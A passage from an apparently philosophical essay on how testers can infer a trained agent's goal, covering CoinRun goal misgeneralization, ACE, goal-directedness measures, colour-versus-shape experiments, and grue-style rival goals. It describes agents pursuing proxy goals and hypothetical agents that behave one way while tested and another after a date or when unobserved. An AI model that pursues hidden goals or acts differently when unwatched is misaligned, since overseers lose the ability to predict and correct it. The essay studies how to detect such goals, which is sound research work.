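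Armstrong and colleagues used the same general approach on CoinRun, with a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, which provided examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. It then explored 50 levels with relocated coins, without any information about rewards, moving mostly to the right and saving the images from the first 50 time steps. From the two sets of images, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one that gave high scores for being at the right-hand end and one that gave them for getting the coin.

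A person then compared two images, one typical of high scores under each candidate, and picked the one that showed the intended goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps with the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version did without the person and pursued the average of the two candidates. Both did better than the standard agent and the crude baseline on levels with relocated coins:

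| Policy | What it pursued | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Crude baseline | Nothing, it only moved right, with or without a jump | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | Whatever it had learned from the ordinary levels | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | The average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | The candidate that the person picked | 71.70% |

The ACE agent led the baseline by 16.20 percentage points, more than four times the standard agent's lead. Some of the difference may come from the ACE agent's extra practice on levels of this kind. But the ACE agent also turned back for a coin where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, which is hard to explain by better jumping or dodging more monsters.

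ACE aimed to build a better agent, and its two candidates were hypotheses about what the designers had rewarded. A tester could also use them to investigate the standard agent, by running it on levels where the candidates give different scores. The person's choice between the images isn't necessary, since the true reward for one relocated coin would have been enough to identify the right candidate. It is harder to do without the 50 levels with relocated coins, which the researchers supplied.

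### What makes the models disagree usefully

ACE was a trade secret in 2023, but *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version for classifying images and text works. Suppose two heads have both learned to label the cows and camels. For a cow in the desert, one head gives "cow" a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4, so the probability that the first answers "cow" and the second "camel" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For a cow on grass, both heads give "cow" a probability of 0.95, so the probability of that disagreement is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. ACE picks the new cases with the highest probabilities of disagreement and trains the heads to disagree more confidently about only those cases.

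One experiment trained ACE on pictures of birds against different backgrounds, with labels only for the type of bird. One of ACE's heads classified the bird correctly in 92.8% of test pictures, and another classified the background correctly in 90.7%. An ordinary network scored 84.7% on birds and 63.1% on backgrounds. Most of the training pictures paired each type of bird with its usual background, but the exceptions gave the heads some help in telling the two apart.

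The user must tell ACE the minimum share of new cases on which the hypotheses should disagree. Daniels and colleagues tried 10% and 50%, and the 50% setting performed poorly when the true share was lower. This makes ACE harder to combine with random changes. If a program moves the coin in one level out of 30, at most about 3% of the levels will separate "get the coin" from "go right". Either setting would push the heads to disagree on levels where the two hypotheses agree. To find the right share, Daniels and colleagues propose trying several and watching for a jump in the error. This signal was strong on artificial pictures and weaker on realistic ones.

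They also acknowledge that the heads may learn to disagree because of some unrelated feature. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For example, suppose four new photographs all show cows, and seven heads label them 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110, where 1 means "cow" and 0 means "camel". Any two heads agree on at most two photographs, so the heads are very diverse, but none gets more than two of the four right. The proof extends this to any number of photographs.

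In practice the methods do much better than that, so something else must lead them to sensible hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues show that the network's design is part of the reason. They divided ten kinds of small photograph into two groups and trained networks of two designs to tell the groups apart, using a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains each new model to contradict the one before. They kept the training photographs the same and changed only the unlabelled ones. With one unlabelled set, the simpler design reached 89.2% accuracy and the other, a ResNet, reached 56.7%. With a different set, the simpler design fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%. Guessing would give about 50%.

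Benoit and colleagues built the two sets to produce this reversal, so it shows what can happen, not what usually does. But on two standard collections of photographs, no design did best on both, and the second-best design did 10 to 20 percentage points worse than the best. Training more than two models didn't help, so a tester can't count on extra models to catch an unforeseen goal.

Later methods need less data or training. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trains disagreeing models without a separate set of new data. *DIVERSE*, a 2026 method, adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and, without retraining it, searches for settings that change the predictions but keep the accuracy the same. Neither method solves the problem in CoinRun. If every available image shows the coin beside the end wall, two models can disagree about those images,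 but it's impossible to tell from them whether the disagreement has anything to do with the coin.

### Whether unnamed networks refute the premise

ACE's two candidates in CoinRun challenge premise 5, that representing a goal requires concepts. They are networks that turn images into scores, and they worked before anyone called one of them "the coin". The network that scored coins highly learned to do so from images labelled only "rewarded" or "unrewarded". If telling coins from other things is enough to have the concept of a coin, the network had it, but by Gareth Evans's standard it almost certainly did not. The same goes for end walls and the imagined network that recognised them.

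These methods refute premise 5 if it is about nameable concepts that a person or program can use in other thoughts, but they leave premise 4 standing, because the program represents the rival goals and chooses cases by comparing them. Because the tester's-concept thesis needs both premises, its strict form fails here, as it did for the tester with a ready-made list of states.

A network's architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others, which is a way of sorting situations, but this falls well short of supplying the missing concepts, such as that of a coin. Daniels and colleagues do define the hypotheses they want to find as human concepts, and they assume that the boundaries of such concepts fall where there are few borderline cases. ACE steers its heads towards such boundaries. If the assumption is wrong for some goal, ACE may settle on a hypothesis that has fewer borderline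 cases but matches no agent's goal.

The tester's concepts are more likely to be found in the choice of new data. Benoit and colleagues point out that when two hypotheses agree on all the unlabelled data, no method of this kind can tell them apart. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by including levels with relocated coins in ACE's data. They had those levels because they already knew from Langosco and colleagues' work that the coin was the thing to move. A random level generator could have produced similar levels without that knowledge, but only if its programmer had let it vary the coin's position.

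## Which features the tester varies and records

The methods that worked without a guess about the goal all started from something a person had supplied, such as a list of states, a grid of features or a batch of levels with relocated coins. They therefore support a weaker claim than the tester's-concept thesis. A tester has to choose which features of the situation to vary and which outcomes to record, but doesn't have to guess the goal. This weaker claim combines the sorting thesis with the recording thesis, that a test yields a result only if some differences in behaviour count and others don't.

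The choice of which outcomes to record is easy to overlook. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end in half of the runs and at the right end in the rest. The mouse always runs right, because there is a warm lamp there. A tester who records only whether the mouse gets the cheese will see it succeed in half of the runs, as it would if it ran at random. Recording which end the mouse reaches would show that it always goes right.

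### Scoring a mouse's interest in cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that makes this choice explicit. They start from Dennett's view that a system has a goal to the extent that supposing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the improvement in prediction that comes from supposing a goal instead of random behaviour. They illustrate it with a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and then runs towards it or away from it:

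1. The tester draws a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect which. Here S is the side the cheese is on, D is the mouse's move (towards the cheese or away), and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. The tester marks D as the decision and T as the target variable, the feature of the world over which a candidate goal is defined. The candidate goal is a utility function U, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
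3. The tester works out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every possible level of competence. At each level, the model mouse is as random as it can be while still doing that well, so the tester assumes as little as possible about it. For a single decision, the model mouse takes each action d with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]). If β is 0 it moves at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it gets the cheese.
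4. The tester finds the β that best predicts the real mouse, and compares those predictions with random ones.

For one decision with two options, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(D | S) − ln ½]

Here π_β is the model mouse's policy, and the average is over what the real mouse does.

Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The model mouse does so with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the real mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for this task. Longer tasks have higher maximums because each decision adds evidence.

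Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, since its behaviour is just as predictable. So a high score shows that the cheese affects what the mouse does, but not that the mouse wants it.

### The target variables do the work

The tester doesn't need to know the utility function, because the calculation can take the highest score across all utility functions over the target variables. For the mouse there are effectively only three: it can prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. MacDermott and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a tester suspects that a content recommendation system is trying to influence its users' preferences, but doesn't know in which direction. The tester can make those preferences the target without specifying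 a direction, but must first have thought of preferences as a possible target.

The score depends on which variable the tester chooses as the target. The mouse that always runs to the lamp scores 0 under every utility function if the target is whether it gets the cheese, but the same runs give it the maximum score of 0.69 if the target is which end of the corridor it reaches. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be highly directed towards something nobody thought to measure, in which case its score can be misleadingly low. They therefore interpret the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and don't take a low score to show that the system has no goal.

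Including every variable can make the measure uninformative, because the variables then include the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues admit that every deterministic policy is fully goal-directed towards its own actions if the utility function can be as complicated as necessary. Suppose a mouse makes ten turns in a maze by following a meaningless list it has memorised. A utility function that rewards exactly those ten turns predicts its behaviour perfectly, so the mouse gets the maximum score of 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think there is little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

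The method avoids the problem by leaving actions out of the target variables. If they were included, a purposeful mouse and an aimless one could get the same score, so the choice of variables is more than a practical limit on the method. This is the best argument for the recording thesis. The alternative, a penalty for complicated utility functions, would require some standard of complexity instead.

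The score also covers only behaviour in the situations the tester has sampled. On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent would score highly whether the tester took the coin or the right-hand end as its target. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's surroundings might separate true goals from spurious ones that accompany them.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

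Their main example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the tester changes the ice so that the mouse ends up where it intended only a quarter of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese should start choosing left once it has learned about the new ice, while a mouse acting from habit will keep choosing right.

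This doesn't yet show whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about being on the right, because a mouse that wanted to be on the right would also change its choice. To find out, the tester makes the cheese independent of where the mouse goes, for example by handing it out at random. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

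An algorithm can run these experiments without a hypothesis about the goal. It takes the variables in pairs, holds the others fixed, and checks whether changing one of the pair affects the other. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the tester can control how every variable works.

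But the tester has to supply the variables. If the tester includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, the algorithm will classify the position as something the mouse values for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model, and that their algorithms don't determine which variables to use. They advise, for instance, that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

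Kenton and colleagues add that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm finds agents at all. The level of detail can also affect how many agents it finds. They model a simple actor-critic system, like the one in the CoinRun agent, as two agents, because the critic aims to predict the reward accurately and the actor aims to follow the critic's advice. A model with fewer variables represents the same system as a single agent pursuing the reward. They consider both descriptions accurate.

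Their definition also means that a trained network with fixed weights generally isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The network and its training process together count as an agent. To apply the definition to CoinRun, a tester would have to change the game, retrain the network and compare the resulting policies. That might reveal what the training favours, but the tester would still have to move the coin to find out what a particular trained network does.

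MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", which describe how other variables behave. The algorithm finds an agent in a model of a mouse and its cheese when those labels are included, but not in essentially the same model without them. The method therefore depends on both which variables the tester includes and how the tester classifies them.

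### A yellow gem or a red line

A tester can also choose a feature that doesn't match anything the agent responds to. After the experiments with coins and cheese, in which location was the misleading cue, Langosco and colleagues tried a case where location couldn't help. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent sometimes got stuck in a corner, but it usually went for the gem, choosing it 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape.

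The testers chose two features to set against each other and recorded which object the agent reached, so they didn't need to guess the goal correctly. But in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the task and ran them for more than 10 million episodes. They found that "colour" was too crude a description of what the agents had learned.

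They also found a flaw in the original test. The software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line invisible in about half and the gem invisible in about 20%. If the objects disappeared independently, an agent with no preference that went to whatever it could see would reach the gem first in about 65% of levels. The 89% result is too high for invisibility alone to explain, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it appeared.

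Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore used small mazes in which the agent could see both objects, and redrew the objects in pure colours. The first agent they trained on a yellow line again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Most of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and its training levels, also preferred the gem.

Surprisingly, when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents could no longer find their way to either object efficiently.

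The explanation they propose is that an image reaches the agent as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by its red component, its green component or both. Against a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green grid at all, and a green line doesn't appear in the red one. An agent that relied on a single grid, and preferred lines to gems whenever both showed up there, would choose as follows:

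| Objects on offer | Agent that relies on the red grid | Agent that relies on the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem, red line | Detects both, takes the line | Detects only the gem, takes the gem |
| Yellow gem, green line | Detects only the gem, takes the gem | Detects both, takes the line |
| Red line, green line | Detects and takes the red line | Detects and takes the green line |

The agent that relies on the green grid would seem to prefer colour to shape in the first test and shape to colour in the second, although it follows the same rule in both.

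To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a yellow line against a black background. When offered a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both grids. The agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected from the table. But the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

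Reliance on a single colour component explains much of the original behaviour, but it doesn't explain another result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so that the line appeared only in the red grid. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that grid, so they expected the agents to prefer it to a red gem. About half of the agents pursued the gem, and the researchers don't know why.

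Since the agents in each group differed only in their random seeds, "agents trained this way prefer colour" isn't a safe generalisation even for this small maze. Some preferences were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A tester who trained ten agents would probably have missed it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the problem by varying the colour of the line further than Langosco and colleagues had. They could try green and blue without first suspecting the three grids. They also recorded how many steps each agent took, which helped because the choice of object alone wouldn't have revealed the trouble with the blue line. But they needed the concept of a colour component to explain the results, and then to choose the comparison between red and green lines. This supports the weaker claim about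 how testers find a revealing result, but something closer to the tester's-concept thesis about how they follow it up.

### When changing one feature changes two

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with total cholesterol. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial in which patients with medium total cholesterol are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients with high levels. This result doesn't reveal the effect of lowering total cholesterol, because the total is mostly made up of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two patients with the same total can therefore face quite different risks, and changing the total is ambiguous unless the trial specifies which component changes.

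"Changing the colour of the line" is ambiguous in the same way. Turning a yellow line red removes its green component, turning it green removes its red component, and turning it blue removes both and adds a blue one. An agent that relies on the green grid would fail to detect the line after it turned red but would still detect it after it turned green.

*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) presents the philosopher James Woodward's criteria for choosing variables in causal explanations as a list of seven. Among other things, researchers should choose variables that they can change independently of one another, whose changes have unambiguous effects, and whose relationships remain stable when background conditions change. "Colour" does badly on the last two. The results with red and green lines differed noticeably in mazes with textured backgrounds but were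 much more alike when the background was black. The separate amounts of red and green do better because a tester can change either one alone and interpret the effects more easily.

These criteria are useful because a tester can apply them without knowing the agent's goal. If two ways of changing a feature have opposite effects, the tester should probably split it. But someone has to try both ways first, and the criteria don't supply the finer features to replace the original.

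Rice objects that Woodward's criteria apply only when the aim is causal explanation, whereas most choices of variables depend first on the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Scientists therefore settle on the best variables they can use, which may not be the best there are. Practical limits also shape tests on agents. Training one agent took about 40 hours on a graphics processor in the original maze, compared with 40 minutes in the simplified maze. Training 1,000 agents would therefore take about 40,000 hours in the original maze and under 700 in the simplified one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could examine the effect of the random seed so thoroughly only because they had simplified the maze.

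There may be no single correct set of variables. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) builds on a proof that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. For example, a tester could describe a line by its amounts of red and green, or by the sum of the two and the difference between them. Both pairs contain the same information. An agent that relies on the green grid is easier to describe with the first pair, which is a reason to prefer that pair when testing it. The second pair would be simpler for an agent that responded to the combined brightness of red and green.

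### Any cheese, this cheese or relief from hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any measure of goals can be objective, and they use the example of a mouse that wants cheese. They ask whether the mouse wants to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. They also ask which part the mouse would go for if someone separated the cheese from its proteins. These questions illustrate the general problem of distinguishing a goal with certain conditions from a goal with those conditions and one more.

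Finer tests can settle finer questions. To find out whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, the tester can swap it for another, and to find out whether it wants relief from hunger, the tester can feed it first. If a goal might or might not include each of ten further conditions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible goals. But ten tests can be enough to identify the right one, provided the tester can vary each condition separately and the mouse responds reliably. In a real case, the experiments with coloured lines, finer tests partly answered a finer question.

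An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues supports the objection and shows how a finer test could meet it. They calculated the best policies for an agent crossing a small grid to reach a goal region, which they enlarged from one square to four. With the true reward as the candidate goal, the agent's score fell from 37.8 for one square to 18.9 for four. When the candidate goal could instead be any utility function over the agent's positions, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so "reach these particular squares" predicted its behaviour better than "reach any square in the region".

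The score therefore favoured the narrower goal, although the policy was optimal for the wider one. A tester could correct this by starting the agent next to one of the farther goal squares. From there, a policy optimal only for the nearer squares would head for them, but one optimal for the whole region would have no reason to.

This reply has limits. Ten tests can deal with ten conditions, but the list of conditions may be incomplete, and each new one requires another test. The tester may also be unable to vary some conditions separately. For example, it's hard to give a mouse something that has the taste, smell and nutrients of cheese but isn't cheese.

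Rajcic and Søgaard give an example that shows a different limit. A mouse has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They suggest that its goal is still cheese, because an agent's surroundings partly determine its goal. If a tester offered the mouse a yellow sponge and it ran to the sponge, the tester would know what it was disposed to do, but someone who agreed with Rajcic and Søgaard could say that the mouse had mistaken the sponge for cheese. As with the frog and the pellet, the disagreement would be about what makes something a goal, and offering the mouse more yellow objects wouldn't settle it.

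People who agree about the test results may still disagree about how broadly to describe them. Suppose a pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson cards but not at green ones. "It pecks at red" seems a better description than "it pecks at scarlet". Woodward's principle of proportionality applies to such cases. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* describes it as his criterion for how fine-grained a causal variable should be. Roughly, the variable should include the differences that matter to the effect and leave out the rest.

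But suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. "Red, tickling or food" then covers more of the conditions under which it pecks, yet seems a worse explanation than "red". Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that accounts like Woodward's favour explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost empty. If Franklin-Hall is right, a tester could know exactly when the pigeon pecks and still have no general rule for deciding how broadly to state its goal.

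Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the tests don't determine how broadly to describe a goal, but that doesn't make the results subjective. Two testers who choose the same variables and watch the same mouse should both score it 0.19, whatever they think about mice. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their own score similarly, as evidence relative to the variables the tester has chosen.

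## Rival goals that survive every test so far

Even with well-chosen variables, a tester can run only finitely many tests, and some rival goals will fit all the results. Suppose a CoinRun agent has run to the right, past the coin, in every test so far. Its goal seems to be "go right", but the results fit "go right in levels tested before 2030, and otherwise get the coin" equally well. More tests this year can't separate the two goals. A test in 2030 could, but if the agent still went right, the same rival with 2040 in place of 2030 would fit all the results.

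The same problem arises without the date. Thirty on-off features have more than a billion combinations. A tester who tries a million of them leaves nearly all untested, and for each untested combination there is a rival goal that differs from "go right" only there.

Knowing what the agent can detect rules out some rival goals. The CoinRun network that Langosco and colleagues trained receives one image at a time and has no memory or clock. Once its weights are fixed, the same image produces the same probabilities for each move, so the network can't behave differently in 2030 unless the images change. But it could follow a rival that depends on the image, such as "go right unless there are three monsters in view". A system that can work out the date could also follow a rival that depends on the date.

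More results of the same kind don't help. If two goals g₁ and g₂ give the same probability to all the results D, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between them where it started:

P(g₁ | D) / P(g₂ | D) = P(g₁) / P(g₂)

This holds however many tests have been run, so a tester who sets the dated rival aside must have some reason other than the test results.

### Grue and quus

The dated rival is modelled on Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that people examined before t was green, so it was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colours, green and blue respectively, for any emerald that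 nobody examined before t.

A grue emerald that nobody examines until after t was blue all along, so no emerald has to change colour. Similarly, an agent with the dated goal wouldn't have to change its mind in 2030, because it would already be going for the coin in any level where nobody was testing it.

Goodman asked why some generalisations gain support from their instances and others don't. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to think other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the other men are. Only the claim about copper lets us infer what would happen in a case that hasn't come up, such as that the stone on the desk would conduct electricity if it were copper. A goal hypothesis has to be like the claim about copper, because testers want to know what the agent would do in levels they haven't run.

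Saul Kripke used a similar example to ask what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. He defined "quus" as follows:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant "quus", a rule that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so they should have answered 5. All their earlier answers fit both rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) extends the problem to desires, because a desire also divides outcomes into those that accord with it and those that don't.

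Grue raises a problem about evidence, since an emerald has a colour whether or not anyone has looked at it. Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that there is any fact about which rule a person was following. The person's dispositions don't determine the rule, because the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for numbers too large for the person to add.

The dated rival for CoinRun is mostly a problem of the first sort, because there is a fact about what the trained network would do in a new level. A rival closer to Kripke's would be "go right in every level that the game can display, and get the coin in any other". No possible run of the game could distinguish this from "go right". A tester who only wants to predict the agent can ignore the difference, but one who wants to know what the agent is really pursuing may not be satisfied.

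### Why the rival isn't simply more complicated

"Go right" is shorter to state in English, but that depends on which words English has, so it doesn't show that the goal is simpler. Goodman made this point with a second invented word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours in the definition of "grue". We can do the same with goals by saying that an agent "roins" if it goes right in levels tested before 2030 and gets the coin in all others. It "coights" if it gets the coin in levels tested before 2030 and goes right in all others.

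In English, the definitions of "roin" and "coight" both mention a date. But for someone who grew up with them as basic words, neither needs a definition, and our "go right" means "roin in levels tested before 2030, and coight in all others". Rudolf Carnap suggested excluding words whose definitions mention particular times or places, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, which words those are depends on the language one starts with.

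David Lewis showed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that, without some limit on vocabulary, any theory can be made as simple as one likes. For any theory, however complicated, we can introduce a word F that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it isn't. The whole theory can then be stated as "everything is F".

Computer scientists often measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and give a program of ℓ bits a prior probability of 2^−ℓ. If "go right" takes 20 bits and the dated rival takes 50, then "go right" is 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely before any tests. But the lengths depend on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes them by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two, and that translator can be arbitrarily long. In a language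 built around "roin", the odds could be a billion to one in favour of the rival, and the tests so far would not correct them.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it in far more of their past predictions. By this standard, "go right" easily beats "roin". But the standard explains people's choice of hypothesis by the language they already use, so it gives someone whose language has always used "grue" and "roin" no reason to change.

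### The list of goals behind a simplicity prior

Langosco and colleagues take their definition of goal misgeneralization from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* compares two explanations of a path through a grid containing four coloured balloons. Either the path belongs to an agent heading for one of the balloons, or it belongs to a device that chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are four possible goals and about 10¹⁴ possible devices. The agent and device explanations each start with a probability of one half.

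Langosco and colleagues applied this to their 20-by-20 grid. For each type of path τ, they compared its probability under the goal explanation, p_agt(τ), with its probability under the device explanation, p_dev(τ). The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Type of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
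| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the difference of 15.9 means that a goal explains the path about 8 million times as well as a device does. In the third row, a device explains the path slightly better than a goal does.

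Langosco and colleagues gave the same prior to every accessible square and to "reach the marked goal". This prior is neutral only between the goals on their list. Suppose there are 400 squares, and the list instead contains all 160,000 goals of the form "reach square A before 2030 and square B after that", where A and B may be the same. If the agent heads for one particular square in every test this year, 400 of these goals fit the results perfectly, but only one keeps the same square from 2030. With equal priors, the tester would be 99.75% confident that the agent will head somewhere else from then on.

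In one version of their method, Orseau and colleagues let the agent change goals, because people often change their minds partway along a path. The agent switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). In one example, the path heads for the magenta balloon and then turns towards the green one. The negative logarithm of the path's probability is 30.3 for an agent that can switch, 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent that can't switch. The same path therefore counts as clearly goal-directed or clearly not, depending on whether the tester allows switching.

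This rule gives a lot of probability to rivals that involve a change. After 99 steps without a switch, the probability of getting through the next 100 without one is 100/101 × 101/102 × … × 199/200, which is exactly one half. Langosco and colleagues left switching out. That was reasonable for their grid, where they had constructed the paths themselves, but it meant they excluded such rivals before looking at any path.

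Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are subjective and reflect the observer's background knowledge. A simplicity prior can set aside the rival goal that refers to a date, but it does so because the tester has described the possible goals in terms of squares or balloons rather than dates. The choice therefore depends on the tester's concepts.

### Wanting to go right, or failing to go left

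Simplicity has a further problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy. A tester sees only the policy. If an agent always runs right, at least three odd explanations fit:

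- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces running right whatever the reward is.
- The agent gets a reward for each action it actually takes, and its planner picks the most rewarding action.
- The agent gets a penalty for each action it actually takes, and its planner picks the worst action.

A short program can construct each of these from the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any language where such programs are short, all three are close to the simplest explanations available. They also prove that every explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, with the opposite reward and a planner that acts as if its reward were reversed. For example, an agent that wants to go right and is good at it behaves identically, in every environment, to one that wants to avoid going right and reliably fails. The experiments that Amin and Singh designed to identify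 rewards therefore can't separate the two.

Opposite goals can fit the same behaviour equally well under the method of Orseau and colleagues. They assume that an agent picks a wrong move with probability ε, and treat every value of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose an agent in a corridor can move only left or right, and moves right ten times. If it wants the right-hand end, the probability of these moves is the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰, which is 1/11. If it wants the left-hand end, the probability is the average of ε¹⁰, which is also 1/11, so the method can't distinguish between the two goals.

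When three of the four possible moves are wrong at every step, the explanation that the agent is always mistaken must divide its probability among those three. Over ten steps, it therefore gives the observed moves a probability 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times lower than the rival explanation does. In the corridor, where the two explanations tie, the tester can break the tie by assuming that agents usually pick the right move, so that ε is less than one half.

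Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they concern what counts as acting rationally, and observations alone can't supply them. They were mainly interested in people, and argue informally that any sensible account of what humans want is complicated because it has to include all our biases. That argument is less convincing for a small game-playing agent. The mirror-image result applies to any agent, but few testers would hesitate to assume that an agent that reaches the end of 98% of levels isn't trying to avoid the end.

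### Divisions in the world

Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language people speak and even if there had never been any intelligent life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives the examples of green, which is more natural than grue, and addition, which is more natural than quus. Lewis held that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and that other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined from these.

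In Lewis's example, a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter always follows a few steps behind his cat Bruce. Bruce is a much better candidate than the chunk for what a name refers to, because the density and chemical composition of matter change abruptly at his edges but not at the chunk's. Similarly, a CoinRun level changes abruptly at the end wall, but nothing in the game changes on 1 January 2030, the date used in the rival goal.

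If Lewis is right, a tester has an objective reason to prefer "go right" to the dated rival, and the tester's vocabulary is good to the extent that it matches the world's divisions. Several philosophers doubt that naturalness can do this job:

- Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, points out that "green" is itself messy. An object is roughly green if the light it gives off or reflects has a peak near 540 nanometres, but some objects, such as a red LED that looks white when it is off, reflect one colour and emit another. A full definition also has to say which conditions are normal.
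- Theodore Sider has raised the worry that "green" and "grue" might both have infinitely long definitions in terms of fundamental physics. They would then come out equally natural.
- *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* distinguishes the properties that matter in metaphysics from those that it is rational to project. The same properties need not play both roles.

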